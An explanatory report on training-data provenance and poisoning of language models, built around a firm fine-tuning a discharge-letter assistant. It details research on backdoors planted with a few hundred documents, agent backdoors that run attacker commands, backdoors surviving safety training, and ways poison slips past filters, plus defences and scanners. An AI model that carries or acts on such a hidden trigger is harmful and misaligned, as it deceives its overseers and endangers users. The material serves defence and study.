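Two other models carry what Discharge 1.1 learned from the letters. The 4-bit model is a copy of it, and Discharge 1.2 started from its weights. The firm should also block Discharge 1.1 itself, since it would go live again if a bad update forced the firm to return to an earlier version. The referral sorter never used the letters and can keep running.

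A question about a single letter is harder to answer. Version 1 contained the same letters plus some duplicates, so Discharge 1.0 was trained on them too, although its training file has a different hash. The firm can deal with this by also hashing each letter separately. At 32 bytes each, 60,000 hashes take up less than 2 megabytes.

### What the base model's provider discloses

The firm can record little about the base model beyond its name and version. The provider largely decides whether to disclose what the model was trained on.

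The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template for this summary as a "common minimal baseline". It has sections for public and private datasets, crawled websites, data from users, and synthetic data. Providers also describe how they handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the provider must publish the summary on its website and everywhere it distributes the model, by the time the model goes on the EU market. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to publish theirs.

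Providers were slow to comply. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four labelled summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On August 2, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind much of this work, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running list of summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 and now includes all six of the large providers that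 had published nothing in January. The group thinks 46 models that lack a summary should have one.

The summaries give little detail. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they used. The lab gave most of the summaries a C for transparency, which is harsh because its method treats optional fields as compulsory and the law asks for broad coverage rather than technical detail. But without knowing the edition, the software firm can't check whether the base model was trained on a page that someone has since found to be poisoned.

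Regulatory pressure may improve this. Just before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office was expected to deal first with issues such as safety and security. The AI Accountability Lab, citing press reports, now says the office is also investigating the summaries.

A customer can also ask for an AI bill of materials. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that users can check whether a newly found flaw affects them. The AI version adds the datasets, base model and training code, ideally with versions and hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills, have fields for models and datasets, and a firm with a good register could generate a bill for every model automatically. Each bill would cover only one model, so a customer would have to search all of them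 to find every model that used a particular dataset.

Customers shouldn't expect to receive one unless the contract requires it. Providers often omit even simpler documents. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which found that only 44.2% of the models there had a model card. The joint guidance proposes something less demanding, a formal certificate that the provider's training data contained no *known* compromised data. A provider could truthfully sign this without checking its data, so the customer should also ask what checks it ran.

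### Customers' fine-tuning data

When the software firm uploads its letters, the platform operator stores them on its machines alongside other customers' files. CoSAI makes the operator of a managed platform responsible for supplying identity systems and encryption, and the contract has to assign the remaining responsibilities.

To isolate customers from each other, the operator gives each one separate storage and encryption keys, and lets a training job read only the files of the customer that started it. The tuned weights need the same protection. Operators often run one shared base model and add a small set of extra weights for each customer, so a routing mistake can send one hospital's request to a model that has memorised another hospital's letters. The operator can test for this by setting up two accounts, fine-tuning a model in the first on a file about an invented patient with an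 unlikely name, and then asking about that patient from the second. Isolation has failed if details from the file come back, but their absence is only some evidence that it works, not proof.

Retention terms should set a period for each kind of copy: the uploaded file, processed versions of it, intermediate models, logs and backups. Suppose the operator deletes uploads after 30 days but keeps backups for 90. A backup made on day 30 still contains the uploads on day 120, so "we delete your data after 30 days" would be misleading. The firm should keep its own fixed copy for as long as it has permission, because it can't investigate a poisoned file that the operator has deleted.

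Many platforms promise business customers that they will not train general models on their data by default. The firm should check the exact wording, since permission to "improve our services" could cover training, and staff who review data for abuse may keep samples. The hospital allowed the firm to use the letters only for the discharge assistant, so the firm has no right to let the operator train on them and must refuse any setting that would allow it. If the operator also sells its own models in the EU, the firm can compare the promise with the user-data section of those models' public summaries. Some summaries lack that section. Blankvoort and colleagues found that Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model left it out.

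### Why deletion does not reach the model

Suppose a patient asks the hospital to remove her letter from the training data. The firm makes a new version of the file without it and has the operator erase the old copies. The joint guidance covers erasure, with methods such as overwriting a drive or destroying its encryption key. Erasing the copies does not remove whatever the model learned from the letter.

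Training changes the weights in many small steps. In its simplest form, each step is:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the error on the current batch of letters rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The gradient depends on the current weights, so once the patient's letter has shifted them, it affects every later step. The firm can't subtract the letter's contribution afterwards because the model doesn't store it separately. The NSA and its partners warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data by analysing a model's outputs, which they call model inversion. Deleting the file therefore doesn't justify relaxing the model's sensitivity label.

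The reliable remedy is to fine-tune the original base model again without the letter. This is often affordable. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so passing 90 million tokens through a model with 520 billion weights takes about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations. On chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second, that is about 195 chip-hours. The firm could collect removal requests and retrain every month or quarter. The provider of a base model would need about 24 million chip-hours at the same speed to remove one page from 11 trillion tokens of training data, so it is unlikely to retrain for one person.

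If the firm retrains Discharge 1.1, it also has to rebuild Discharge 1.2 from the new weights, because 1.2 started from the old ones. It then has to make a new 4-bit copy, delete all the old weights and test the replacements. If it adjusts the existing weights instead, a tester can show only that the model did not reproduce the letter in response to the prompts they tried.

Deletion also conflicts with an append-only ledger, which nobody is supposed to edit. The firm can avoid the problem by keeping the letters in separate storage and only their hashes in the ledger. When it deletes a letter, it adds a ledger entry with the date and the models trained on that letter. The hash may still count as personal data, so the firm should get legal advice on how long to keep it.

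## How little poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the backdoors they tested needed about the same number of poisoned samples however much training data the model had. Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining text. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, that share is 11 billion tokens, or millions of documents. If attackers did need a fixed share, the largest models would be the safest because they are trained on so much text.

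### 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations of model size and corpus. For each combination, they made versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, training each version three times with different random settings.

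The backdoor made a model write gibberish when a trigger appeared in its input. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For 300 test prompts, they compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, which meant the text was visibly degraded.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was tiny:

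250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text. The largest model had about 22 times as much clean text to dilute the poison, but this didn't affect whether the attack worked.

The backdoors also appeared after the models had read a similar number of poisoned documents in each run. Anthropic's charts show gibberish output from the two largest models rising steeply after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which fits the failure of attacks that used only 100.

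### Why dilution doesn't help much

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published versions saved during training. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on rather than their share of the data. It made little difference whether the researchers started from a version saved early in Pythia's original training, halfway through or near the end.

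The researchers found that poison was less efficient when many poisoned examples shared one batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned text. Their experiments don't explain why clean text fails to undo those updates. One plausible reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

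The poisoned share still matters for damage that does not depend on a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)ᵃ

They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share, the exponent *a* should normally be 2. Cutting that share to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. In their training runs, the exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length, but the damage still shrank as the share did. A huge clean corpus therefore protects against a general loss of quality, but much less against a backdoor.

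### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning data

A customer that fine-tunes a model works with far less data, and Souly and colleagues found that a few dozen bad examples could be enough. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The main result was the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed it. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

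attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here *n* is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same range of data, so this one is not a reliable way to predict what happens with ten million examples.

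The backdoor was also well hidden. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all harmful requests without it. When a request contained a false trigger that looked similar, the model behaved correctly 93% of the time.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API produced similar results. The language-switching backdoor's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, or step size, mattered more than the amount of clean data. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

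Other backdoors need many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that made an agent issue hidden tool calls. Reaching the study's threshold of 90% success took at least 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 was 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the view that the count matters more than the share, but over a narrower range, because no run had more than 3,181 clean examples and 750 poisoned ones were therefore always at least 19% of the total. The clean data also kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger. With too little clean data, the bad behaviour also appeared without the trigger and became easy to spot.

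At the hospital group, 34 doctored letters would be less than 0.06% of the 60,000 used for fine-tuning. A supplier that promised letters "99.9% free of tampering" could include 60 doctored ones and still keep its promise. The software firm should therefore set its limit as a number of letters rather than a percentage. It can't take that number from these experiments because none of them tested a backdoor that leaves a medicine out of a letter, which could require closer to 30 doctored letters or closer to 1,000.

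### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A model normally goes through several more rounds of training between pretraining and release, and these might remove a backdoor. The best-known early test was *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As Souly and colleagues describe it, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, then gave it standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering. This showed that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but not that an outsider could plant one, because the team had put the backdoors in themselves.

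Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data. Their backdoors for making a model produce gibberish survived later training, but those meant to make it give harmful answers mostly did not.

Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data weakened their backdoors, but at very different speeds. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and the backdoor's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 subsequent clean examples.

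The fastest way to weaken the backdoor was to train the model on examples that directly contradicted it. The poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models switched to German when the trigger appeared, so the researchers trained them to answer German questions in English. With at least 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell to below 30%, and similar training brought Pythia's almost to zero. Developers can do this only if they know or guess the hidden behaviour. Ordinary safety training may well contradict a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since it teaches the model to refuse them, but it is much less likely to include examples about blood thinners in discharge letters.

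### From poisoned web text to a working agent

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted only in pretraining could survive everything a developer does afterwards. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of that text.

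The researchers then used clean data in three further stages to turn each model into an agent that carries out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. They fine-tuned the model on about 144,000 examples, trained it to prefer safer answers, and used rewards to train it on 200 command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker on the user's machine.

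The researchers tested two types of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. An ordinary trigger is harmless-looking text that already occurs on the victim's machine, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the poisoning.

For each trigger type, the researchers gave the agent about 1,000 prompts it had not seen in training and tried each one 32 times. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. They argue that this is fair because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for judging the threat, but an operator also needs to know how often a single request goes wrong. The table gives both figures after the last stage of training, averaged over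 three runs.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The runs behind these averages varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7 billion parameter model scored between 24.4% and 83.5% over 32 attempts, with only the random settings changed. These results are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the same amount of poison, the other way ended at 3.2% in its best case, so an attacker also has to get the wording right.

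A single attempt with the rare trigger succeeded 1.8% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 would succeed about 44% of the time (1 − 0.982³²). The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts, with all 32 attempts failing on most prompts. A tester who tried a few prompts many times each could easily miss the backdoor, and would do better to try many different prompts.

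Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. Testing straight after pretraining would not have helped much either. With the rare trigger, the largest model's 32-attempt score was 0.4% at that point and rose to 13.1% after the first round of clean fine-tuning. The researchers explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the backdoor appears. In the hospital example, the software firm's base model can therefore pass its tests and still show a backdoor after fine-tuning on entirely clean letters.

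Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses on the largest model, with the rare trigger and a single run for each dose:

| Poisoned share | Poisoned documents | 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The smallest dose of poisoned data worked slightly better than one 20 times as large, which the researchers attributed to noise. The agent issued the command in about 22 of 32,000 attempts (0.07%). The backdoor was weak, but the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

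### Comparing the two experiments

The smallest amount of poisoned data in the later study, by Hu and colleagues, was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used in the earlier study. The 250 documents reliably made models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish, but the 500,000 tokens made Hu's agent run the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Producing one specific command after three more stages of training is much harder than writing random text before any of them. Hu and colleagues list the earlier study among those whose backdoors survived later training, but Souly and colleagues report that theirs did not.

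Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs across the three model sizes, and the finished agents never issued the command. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Hu's 250 documents contained roughly an eighth as much poison. They averaged only about 200 tokens each, or around 50,000 in total. The headline figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one length of document.

The studies tested model size in different ways, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Souly and colleagues found that size hardly mattered, while Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with every step up in size. In the first study, larger models got more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. In the second, all three model sizes were trained on the same corpus with the same poison, so both the number and the share of poisoned documents were constant. Hu's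 main results therefore can't show whether the number or the share matters.

Some of Hu's extra runs did change both, but they are too noisy to show whether the share of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 poisoned documents, a 1.7 billion parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens scored 20.8% over 32 attempts, while the 4 billion parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 0.8%, which looks like evidence that the share matters. But the 1.7 billion parameter models in the main experiment had about ten times as many poisoned documents, and a higher share of them, yet scored between 0.3% and 9.4%.

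Other studies don't find that bigger models are consistently easier to poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company or product over a rival. With 0.1% poison, the preference that remained after clean fine-tuning was 7.4 percentage points in a 65-million-parameter model and 2.6 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter one. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. A backdoor that stopped models refusing requests worked well at 8 and 12 billion parameters but poorly at 4 billion and below. Another, which changed the sentiment of answers, worked at four sizes but failed at 7 and 70 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the three small models they studied, which may be right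 for their kind of attack but is an extrapolation.

### Frontier scale and real filters

The models in both experiments were far smaller than leading commercial ones. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens is about 42 times the largest that Souly and colleagues used. An attacker could still poison a model trained on it with 250 of their documents if success depends on the number of poisoned documents, but would need about 10,600 if it depends on their share of the corpus. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or applies to more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main obstacle has been getting text into the training data at all, since anyone who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer.

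Both teams skipped that difficulty by adding the poison to the training data themselves. A real developer collects web pages, extracts the text and discards most of it as duplicated, badly written or in the wrong language. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would survive, using public comments on web pages. They simulated the comments in stored copies of real pages, and then applied the published filters of one open model developer. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

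0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Their comparison with the 250-document result makes the attack look easier than it is, because their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain only about 3% of the poisoned text in the original experiment. The estimate also leaves out spam protection that isn't visible in a stored page, and commercial developers may filter more strictly or less strictly. When the researchers had a model rewrite the training text, as some developers now do, this removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

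Independent confirmation would also help. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both backdoor studies, and other groups have had little time to repeat the second, which came out in October 2026.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had begun posting offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats this as data poisoning by the users who had provoked it. They could do this without access to Microsoft's systems because Tay's behaviour changed in response to what they told it. Users can poison a model trained on their conversations in a similar way, though it usually takes longer.

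A more recent case involves state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, cites investigations of the Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda sites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently meant more for the training data of language models than for human readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. This alone doesn't establish that the models were poisoned, because a chatbot with web search can also pick up a false claim while answering a question. TildeOpen's developers excluded the network's sites from their training data anyway.

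Neither case involved a hidden trigger, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign of real poisoning through lapsed domains. That is mildly reassuring, but when a backdoor succeeds, users have nothing to report until the trigger appears, and even then the result may look like an ordinary mistake.

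## Keeping poisoned data out and finding it after training

An operator can delete a poisoned document before training, but afterwards can only look for symptoms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested defences against attacks from different phases of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another. An operator therefore needs several defences, starting with how it chooses its data.

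### Trusted sources

Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources, as the NSA and its partners do, and also suggest giving anonymous web text less weight in training. A model provider can only partly follow this advice, because dropping the open web would remove nearly all of its training data. According to Graf and colleagues, the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%.

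The software firm in the hospital example is better placed because all its letters come from one hospital group. But its provenance records can't show whether a letter was accurate when it was written.

### Filtering and deduplication

Filters for web text mostly measure how well written a page is. Simple rules discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language detector then removes pages in the wrong language, and a small model scores the rest for quality. When Graf and colleagues planted comments in stored web pages, 28.8% of the pages passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, which left 5.5%. The filters removed most of the poisoned pages because they remove most pages of any kind. Only 7.2% of pages with their original comments got through.

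*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by studying tools that feed junk to the programs that collect web pages for AI training. One tool, Poison Fountain, produces faulty code. An audit found defects in 66.5% of its code documents, yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters used for a well-known code dataset. The study recommends checking content's correctness or origin, because neither can be judged from surface quality.

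Deduplication removes repeated documents, so it works against an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times. It had no effect on the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. Hu and colleagues generated their more effective poison from 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 writing styles, which allows 500,000 different documents, so deduplication would find little to remove. Much of this poison also stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, so it had no distinctive format to filter on.

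Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion, and the operator wants fewer than 250 to remain:

poison left = planted documents × (1 − share caught)

10,000 × (1 − 0.975) = 250

The filter must catch more than 97.5% of the poisoned documents, or more than 99.75% if the attacker plants 100,000. It will also discard some clean documents. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% removes a million of them per billion. The operator can do without that much text, but only about one in 100 discarded documents would be poisoned, so anyone searching them for signs of an attack would mostly find clean ones.

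The figure of 250 isn't a safe limit. It comes from one experiment on one behaviour, which tested nothing between 100 documents and 250.

A customer with a small dataset has far fewer false positives to review. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the software firm would have to read 60 of its 60,000 letters. Even at 2% it would have to read only 1,200, so it can use a much stricter filter than a web-scale developer can.

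### Rewriting the training examples

Instead of deciding which examples to discard, a developer can have a language model rewrite all of them, in the hope that triggers and harmful content disappear along the way. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, proposed a version called open-book benign rewriting, which shows the rewriter harmless examples to imitate. It works like this:

1. Software converts a training example into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
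2. It searches a collection of known harmless examples for the ones with the most similar vectors.
3. It joins a safety instruction, those harmless examples and the training example into one prompt.
4. A language model uses the prompt to write a new version of the training example.
5. After repeating this for the whole dataset, the developer fine-tunes on the new versions only.

The developer needs the training data, a rewriting model and a collection it trusts, but not the weights of the model it will fine-tune. Halloran and Bhatt tested the method on five backdoor attacks and four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table compares average attack success under several defences and, for one attack, the total time for rewriting, training and answering test prompts.

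| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success | Total runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Open-book rewriting | Before training | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without examples | Before training | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| Paraphrasing | Before training | 41.0% | 6.4 minutes |
| CROW | During training | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | While answering | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |
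| Quantization | After training | 71.5% | 4.7 minutes |

Open-book rewriting increased the runtime by 38.5%. CleanGen, the best of the earlier backdoor defences in the test, increased it by 619%. CleanGen checks tokens as the model generates them, so it would slow every request for as long as the model was in service, whereas rewriting takes extra time only once.

Plain paraphrasing, which other researchers had designed for hostile prompts, accounted for most of the improvement, bringing attack success down to 41.0%. Adding the harmless examples lowered it by about another ten percentage points. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that such examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but they don't establish a minimum improvement, and they assume that the collection is clean.

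On average, almost a third of the attacks still succeeded, ranging from 16.5% on one model to 44.6% on the largest. The examples mattered more when the poison had no trigger and taught the model to comply with harmful requests. That attack raised the largest model's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1% to 72.0%, or to 33.4% if the researchers rewrote the data first. Rewriting helped a lot, but the model would still be too unsafe to release.

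Rewriting did not lower average scores on seven general benchmarks, but none of them tested whether it preserved doses or medicines. A letter that omits a blood thinner also looks harmless, so a rewriter without access to the patient's record has no basis for restoring the medicine. The software firm should not rely on rewriting for its letters.

### Changing how the model trains

If poison may still be in the data, a developer can try to make the model less likely to learn from it. CROW, one of the defences in the table, adds a penalty during fine-tuning when small disturbances make the model's layers behave inconsistently. The penalty is meant to discourage the model from forming a separate route for triggers. CROW needs clean reference examples and control of the training algorithm, which a customer who uploads a file to a managed fine-tuning service usually doesn't have.

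The results don't justify much effort to get that control. CROW reduced average attack success by only six percentage points, and on one model attacks succeeded more often with CROW (76.1%) than with no defence (68.7%). Training on examples that contradict the backdoor works much better when the developer can guess the hidden behaviour.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark measures the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, so it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor if none of the questions contain the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the correct first token of a command 67.2% of the time after all their training stages, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent, so selecting an agent by this score would have meant choosing a poisoned one.

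An average score can hide a backdoor even when the test set contains the trigger. Suppose the name of one clinic makes the hospital's assistant omit blood thinners, and that clinic writes one letter in 200. A test of 500 letters would include two or three from the clinic. If the assistant got all of them wrong, its overall score would fall by only about half a percentage point. Scoring each clinic separately would make the problem easier to see, provided the firm tested enough letters from each.

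### Scanning the finished model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors even when the trigger and the hidden behaviour are unknown. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than other training data.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, and the output often includes whole poisoned examples. The scanner then picks out strings that recur and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts. When a string is a real trigger, the rest of the prompt tends to have little connection with it in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. The output also tends to become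 more predictable and to differ sharply from what the model writes without the string. The scanner ranks the candidates on these three signals. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample for judging false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5.5% of the time. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers in most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code, which produces varying output.

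These tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model files, so a customer with only API access has to ask the operator or the provider to run it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss some types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

It may also fail when the model hasn't memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Their method doesn't require memorised text. It fine-tunes a second model, which the tester assumes is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy isn't trained on the trigger, so the two models should diverge when a prompt resembles the trigger.

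The gap on triggering prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when the backdoor responded to gushing about Harry Potter. It was only 7 standard deviations above when the backdoor required both a claim to work for the US government and a question about policy. A person has to interpret the ranked list that the method produces, and the test prompts must include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few such prompts by hand, assuming that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for the name of one clinic.

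Testers can also train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is about to take effect. Such classifiers have done extremely well on deliberately built test models, but Halloran and Bhatt cite later work showing that their accuracy depends heavily on how much of the training data was poisoned.

### Comparing a tuned model with its base

A customer without the model files can compare outputs instead. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) introduces a test for poison that has no trigger phrase and takes effect whenever the model does a particular task. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala in every short verse it writes.

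The tester needs access to both the fine-tuned model and its base model, including the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. The method gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and finds the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. This step can't identify poisoning on its own, because benign fine-tuning also changes predictions. The method then samples 90 responses from each model for each of the three tasks and searches the fine-tuned model's responses for words or phrases that the base model never produced. It reports poisoning if any such word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses.

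In the main experiment, the researchers poisoned 108 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The method reported the correct task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had succeeded. The other attacks had barely worked. The method also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning on clean data had taught that model to write "make sure" repeatedly. Generating the tuned model's responses took about 2.3 minutes per task on one high-end chip. Testing all 141 tasks instead of a shortlist of three took about 31 times as long and flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, so the method needs the shortlist to be usable.

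The tester also has to think to include the poisoned task in the list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

The bigger problem for the hospital is that the method looks for added text, so it would miss a blood thinner that the assistant left out. The comparison would also miss poison in the base model, because it excludes any phrase that the base model also produces. The software firm can still use the method to look for planted text, such as the name of a drug brand, but it needs another test for omissions.

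### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

Developers can train a model to ignore a known trigger by showing it the trigger followed by normal text. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that this sometimes removes other backdoors too. The experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, which changed the output's language, sentiment or capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

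The researchers removed one backdoor at a time, using 20 training steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect on the backdoors, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression.

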